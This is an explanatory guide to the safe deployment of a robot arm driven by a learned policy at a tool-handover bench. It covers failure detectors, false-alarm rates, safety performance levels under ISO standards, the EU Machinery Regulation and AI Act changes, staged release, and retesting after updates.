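Distance and speed limits can't detect that the gripper is holding the wrong screwdriver. A *failure detector* monitors the policy for signs that a run is going wrong. It may measure how much the camera images differ from those in the training data, check whether successive action chunks give consistent positions for the arm, or check whether the task has stopped progressing.

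Each signal can mislead. For example, if the software draws 16 candidate action chunks and a mug is in the way, half may pass it on the left and half on the right. The candidates then disagree even though all of them are good, so disagreement alone doesn't show that the robot is uncertain. Comparing each new chunk with the unexecuted part of the previous one is more informative, because a robot that keeps switching sides does have a problem.

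The team also has to choose how strong the signal must be before it stops the arm. One way is to record the signal's highest value in each of 99 successful runs, sort these values in ascending order, and use the 95th as the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. A new worker changes the conditions, so false alarms are likely to rise when the team most wants a reliable detector. The team also has to test the detector on failed runs to measure how many failures it misses, because the threshold is based only on successful ones.

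When failures are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detector has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the bench robot fails in 4% of its 400 handovers per shift, and the detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly stops 5% of the successes. It will raise about 14 correct alarms and 19 false ones per shift. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a dangerous fault that occurs once in 1,000 handovers will lead to about 55 false alarms for every correct one.

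Real monitors can have false-alarm rates well above 5%. The model that checked requests in the HazardArena tests raised a false alarm in a third of the safe fire-related scenes. At the bench, that rate would cause about 130 needless stops a shift, and someone would soon switch the monitor off.

### Asking for help

A stop is less disruptive if the robot can ask a short question and carry on. An arm that has stopped for someone's elbow could light a lamp after three seconds, and an arm that detects two screwdrivers that could be the right one could ask which to bring. Some methods for collecting corrections, such as ThriftyDAgger, already have the robot ask for help during training.

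When only time is at stake, the robot can decide whether to ask the worker a question by estimating the chance of a mistake. If a question takes the worker 5 seconds and a dropped bolt wastes 20, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a drop is above 25%, assuming that the answer prevents the drop. This works only if the robot's estimates are accurate, so that about a quarter of the handovers it gives a 25% chance of failure do fail. The team can check this by letting those handovers run to the end with a dummy hand. The risk of injury should not be weighed against time. If the arm may be about to put a blade against the worker's hand, it should stop, however long the question takes.

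The delay also depends on who answers. If the worker took 5 seconds to answer each of the 33 alarms in the earlier example, they would lose under three minutes a shift. A remote operator who took 30 seconds to check the cameras and reply would hold up the bench for more than a quarter of an hour. But the worker may start pressing "continue" without looking, since more than half the questions are unnecessary. None of the studies discussed here measured how often a robot that hands over tools asks for help without needing it, or how carefully people answer after a month. The team could measure both by occasionally staging a real fault with a blunt tool and counting how many people approve it.

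A robot that asks for help must be able to wait safely, which a humanoid cannot always do, according to *Knowing Their Limits* (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, September 2026). Cutting the power stops an arm that is bolted down, but a humanoid without power collapses, possibly onto someone. Even returning to a neutral standing position can be dangerous on a slippery floor, in a crowd or with an object in hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Siemens used simulation to find the conditions in which a humanoid can stop safely. Their monitor, PRISM, warns an operator when the robot is leaving those conditions, while there is still time to move it somewhere safer. The article gives no rate of missed or false alarms.

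The bench arm can stop safely almost anywhere, but its gripper poses a similar but smaller risk when the power fails. It could drop a screwdriver into the worker's lap if it opens, or trap a finger if it stays shut. A gripper that stays shut but can be forced open by hand avoids both problems, and the team should test it with the power off before anyone sits down at the bench.

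## Safety rules, release and later updates

The protective stop at the bench has to work even when the policy does something nobody tested. Robot standards specify how reliable the stop should be. In the European Union, a law that takes effect in January 2027 determines who has to check it.

### What the robot standard covers

ISO 10218 has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot as its maker sells it, and Part 2 covers the finished installation, including the gripper, tools and surrounding space. The 2025 edition incorporated the rules for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066, along with guidance on grippers and manual loading, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*.

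The new edition no longer uses the term "collaborative robot". It defines a *collaborative task* as a part of the robot's sequence in which the robot and the operator are in the same safeguarded space, according to IDEC, which sells industrial controls. The handover is a collaborative task whichever arm performs it, so buying an arm sold as collaborative doesn't make the bench safe. An exposed blade can still cut the operator when a lightweight gripper is holding it.

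Part 1 now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, as Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports. It also divides robots into two classes with different requirements for those functions. ANSI, the American standards institute, lists a new test of the maximum force a Class I robot can exert.

### Performance levels

Engineers usually rate a safety function on a scale from another standard, ISO 13849. The scale has five *performance levels*, defined by how often the function fails dangerously, meaning that it cannot act when needed. For example, a relay's contacts may weld together, so that pressing the stop button no longer cuts the power.

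| Performance level | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 |
| b | 3 to 10 |
| c | 1 to 3 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 |
| e | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Level d is a common target for robots. Engineers can't test a stop for a million hours to check that it meets this level, so they calculate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and how those parts work together.

Suppose the bench's stop has two separate channels, either of which can halt the arm. Each fails dangerously ten times per million hours, and a check at the start of every eight-hour shift finds any failed channel. The chance that both fail independently in the same shift is

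(8 × 0.00001)² = 0.0000000064

which is less than 0.001 failures per million hours. However, some faults disable both channels at once, such as a surge in a shared power supply. If 2% of failures do this, they add 0.2 per million hours and account for nearly the whole total. The stop reaches level d because its two channels rarely fail for the same reason.

### The gap between testing and level d

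The bench test plan could show only that unintended touches happen in no more than about 1% of handovers. At 50 handovers an hour, that still allows one touch every two hours. The team would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 342 years of continuous running, to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that such failures happen less than once in a million hours. It would have to restart the count whenever it retrained the policy.

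For this reason, engineers usually keep the policy separate from the safety function. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous motion every two hours, and a level d stop catches each one. If the stop fails, the next dangerous motion gets through, probably within a couple of hours. The worker faces at most about one unprotected motion per million hours, compared with 500,000 without the stop.

The calculation covers only hazards that the stop can detect. A robot may stay within every speed and distance limit while slowly bringing a screwdriver towards someone blade first. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), manufacturers must first remove hazards or reduce them through design, then add protection, and only then warn users about what remains. For the screwdriver, this means putting a guard over the blade before adding software that recognises blades.

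### Robots that fall when the power is cut

ISO is writing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need power to stay upright, including two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled machines. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and plans to publish the standard around May 2028, Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation told ZDNet Korea. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. A new ISO working group will also discuss standards for humanoid training data.

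Until 2028, makers have to build their safety cases from standards written for other machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, and fewer examined the standards.

### European law from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as the manufacturer. So if the bench team assembles an arm, a gripper and a policy for its own factory, it must assess the risks and comply with the regulation before anyone uses the robot.

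The law treats machine learning most strictly when it performs a safety function. The strictest list of products includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It also includes machines with such systems built in, but the listing covers only the built-in system. According to a European Parliament summary, an outside body must assess everything on this list. A conventional device that detects people is on a second list with its own assessment procedures.

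If a conventional stop protects the worker, the bench policy only moves tools, so on a plain reading it isn't on the strict list. A trained camera system that triggers the stop might be. The regulation never defines "self-evolving behaviour", as Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The phrase clearly covers a network that keeps learning at work, but less clearly one that was trained once and then stayed fixed.

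For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation adds these requirements:

- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- The manufacturer must make it possible to record safety-related decisions by software and keep the data for a year.

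The ban on hazardous changes also applies to other machines, as does a requirement to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Another general rule covers objects that fall from a machine, so a bench gripper that opens and drops a screwdriver when the power fails would conflict with it.

### What the 2026 changes did

Machinery also came under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, so some manufacturers faced two sets of rules for the same component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), or Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of the overlap. Since 27 July 2026, most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

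*AI omnibus* (2026), from DIGITALEUROPE, which represents the industry that benefits, welcomes the end of double assessment and claims that it saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in the first year. An opinion article in Social Europe objects that AI that protects workers is no longer directly covered by rules written for AI, even though workers can die when it fails. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) is more cautious, stating that the declared aim is to reorganise the duties but that the real effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

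The same law postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for products to the same date in 2028, so the change didn't by itself delay protection. It does leave about a year and a half in which the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full but the extra AI requirements don't. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act as evidence of compliance.

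The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The preamble excludes systems meant solely for automation or convenience, and the bench policy seems to be one of these. But the definition also includes any component whose malfunction endangers people, and a policy that could push a blade at a hand may fit. An independent stop would help the team argue that a policy malfunction doesn't endanger anyone. This is only one reading of the text, and the team should get legal advice before relying on it.

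### Should anyone certify a learned component?

One argument for certifying learned components is that they might recognise things ordinary safety sensors can't. A laser scanner can detect an object 20 centimetres from the gripper, but it can't tell whether the object is a hand, a mug or a child's face. A trained camera system might be able to, and the safe contact speed depends on which it is. If nobody may rely on such a system for safety, the robot has to either approach every object at a speed safe for a face or stay behind a barrier.

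A fixed network can also be easier to test than a person's reactions, because it can process years of recorded video without putting anyone at risk. A detector could run on working robots without controlling them, while engineers count the people it misses. In a year, a fleet of 1,500 arms working 2,000 hours each would collect 3 million hours of data. This evidence would count only if nobody changed the detector during the year and something else reliably recorded every miss.

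The main objection is that learned components don't fail the way relays do. Engineers can measure how quickly relays wear out, but a detector trained without images of grey gloves may miss them every time, so its failure rate depends on how often workers wear them. Adding a second detector helps little if it was trained on the same images. In the earlier calculation, if half of all failures affected both channels instead of 2%, the stop would have at least five dangerous failures per million hours and drop from level d to level b.

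The Machinery Regulation lists uncertainty in the methods for assessing risk as one of the grounds for putting a type of product on the strict list. This ground fits learned detectors well, because none of the sources discussed here gives an accepted way to show that a learned detector reaches level d.

The objections are stronger for the bench. The team can still use a learned detector there, provided the detector can only make the robot more cautious. It may send a stop request when it detects a child or an exposed blade, but it must not be able to cancel a stop or raise a speed limit. This adds false alarms, but the worker still has the conventional protection if the detector misses something.

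Some companies want a closer connection between the part of a robot that handles safety and the part that does the work. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal, in a 2026 story carried by Mint, that in a humanoid the two need to exchange information often. Nvidia's system can then let the robot keep working when conditions are safe. But an error in the policy could weaken the protection through any of these exchanges, so an assessor would have to check every one.

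### How companies release robots now

At the time of that story, Agility Robotics had humanoids working inside a Plexiglas cage at a car-parts factory. A barrier removes most of the problems discussed here because it keeps the robot away from people.

In September 2026, Agility introduced Digit 5, a humanoid meant to work without a cage. It uses cameras and an onboard chip to watch for people, and it moves aside, stops or lowers itself depending on what it detects. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the company's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees when someone comes round a corner. Kneeling makes sense for a machine that falls when it loses power, because it has less far to fall. But the video doesn't show how often the robot fails to detect someone. Agility says the system relies on the company's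 own AI algorithms, so in Europe it could raise the question of whether a learned system performs a safety function.

Other makers design the robot's body to make a fall less dangerous or less likely, whatever the policy does. Neura Robotics says its 80-kilogram humanoid tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate mounts its robot's arms on a heavy wheeled base.

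The robots already common in homes are simple ones, such as vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. In November 2026, Rachman and colleagues described humanoids for housework as prototypes. Homes are a harder setting than the factory bench because a maker of home robots can't control who lives in or visits the house, whereas a factory can keep children and visitors away from the arm and test everyone who will use it.

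### What the incident record shows

The nine bumps in Xu and colleagues' radio study are the best documented of the contacts discussed here between people and robots running learned policies, because the researchers knew which policy was running, recorded the settings and reviewed the circumstances.

News reports contain much less detail. Mint describes a humanoid that danced out of control in a restaurant and another that kicked a small child during a performance in China. Neither account establishes whether the behaviour was learned. A dance may be a fixed routine carried out by a learned balance controller, or an operator may have started it in the wrong place. Tangermann also links workplace robots to injuries, fires and, in extreme cases, deaths. A robot following a fixed program can also crush someone in its path, so those cases aren't evidence about learned policies unless investigators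 establish what controlled the machine.

Humanoid makers say they know of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots. This is weak evidence of safety, because it comes from the makers and some of the robots work behind barriers. The number of robots is also growing quickly. According to Rachman and colleagues, about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024, and 82,000 are projected to ship in 2026. Nobody can calculate an injury rate from the makers' reports without knowing how many hours the robots spend near people.

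A useful report would show the software version, whether a person was steering, which component commanded the motion, and whether a safety function intervened. The records that the Machinery Regulation requires may contain some of this information. However, they are only for demonstrating compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so other manufacturers may never learn from them.

### Releasing the bench robot in steps

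Once the policy has passed the test plan, the team can release it gradually. The team first keeps a barrier between the arm and the worker, as Agility did. The arm puts tools in a tray at the edge of its enclosure, and the worker takes them from outside.

| Step | Who works with the arm | Conditions | Before moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody within reach | Barrier in place | 10 shifts in which every check of the stop passes |
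| 2 | Two volunteers from the tests | Blunt tools, reduced speed, a supervisor at the stop button | 10 shifts with no unintended touch |
| 3 | All tested workers on one shift | Real tools with guarded tips | 60 shifts with no unintended touch |
| 4 | All tested workers on every shift | Normal operation | Monthly review |

By the same calculation as in the tests, ten shifts without a touch rule out an average of more than about one touch every three shifts, and 60 rule out more than one every 20. The safety functions have to meet their performance level before step 2 begins.

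The team should log the following throughout:

- the versions of the policy and the safety software, and the execution horizon
- every stop, filter intervention and near miss, with the measured distances and speeds
- the force at the wrist and every touch found on video
- the tool, and an anonymous code for the worker
- every time someone overrides a warning or resets the arm
- how close workers keep their hands to the arm

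The team should take the arm out of use at once after an injury, a contact above the force limit, a failed check of the stop, or a dangerous motion that the protection should have caught but didn't. Any other benches running the same version should stop too. After a light touch within the limits, the team should pause, watch the video and go back at least one step.

The team needs a numerical limit to detect a gradual decline, because people get used to slow changes. Suppose the safety filter normally intervenes six times a shift. If the interventions are independent, chance alone will produce 13 or more in only about one shift in 110. The team can therefore investigate whenever a shift reaches 13. It should also compare weekly totals, because a rise from six to eight a shift would rarely reach that limit.

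### Why a change reopens the tests

Retraining can change every weight in the network. If the team adds 200 demonstrations with a torque wrench, the policy may also start to hold screwdrivers differently, even though the screwdriver recordings are the same. The earlier clean runs therefore don't show that the new version is safe. Better performance on the job doesn't show this either, because training in the HazardArena tests also made models better at dangerous tasks.

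A new tool changes the physical hazard, even if the policy handles it perfectly. If a wrench adds 1.5 kilograms to the arm's effective mass of 4 kilograms, the energy limits that Römer and colleagues used would lower the permitted speed from 36 to 31 centimetres a second near a free hand, and from 8 to 7 near a trapped hand. Safeguards must also account for the wrench's length.

Test results from one group of workers may not apply to another, even if the policy and the arm stay the same. For example, a test with 30 people from the day shift provides little evidence about how the arm will behave with the night shift if the night shift wears thick gloves.

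| Change | Repeat | Restart release at |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy, moved camera or new execution horizon | All six test stages | Step 2 |
| New tool | Force, speed and distance checks, then all six test stages with the tool | Step 1 |
| New group of workers | Test stage 6 with people from that group | Step 2, for that group |
| New safety software | Checks of every safety function, then all six test stages | Step 1 |

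Under European law's narrower test, a change counts as a *substantial modification* only if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must carry out a new conformity assessment, according to the preamble to the European Union's Machinery Regulation. Retraining that makes a robot touch workers twice as often might not qualify if the existing stop still covers the risk, so the team needs a stricter rule of its own.

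Under Recital 128 of the AI Act, changes a system makes as it continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider set them out in advance and the original assessment covered them. The bench team could adapt this idea by defining an ordinary update as one that may change the policy's weights, for example, but not the speed limits, tools or safety software. The Machinery Regulation's preamble also calls for the original risk assessment to cover planned software updates.

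The full test plan takes about 23 hours, so a team that retrained every week would spend more than half of a 40-hour week on testing. Collecting corrections for a month or two and releasing them as one update is more practical. The team should also keep the previous version in case the new one does worse. It can go back to that version without repeating the tests only if the tools, cameras, safety software and workers are the same as when it tested that version.
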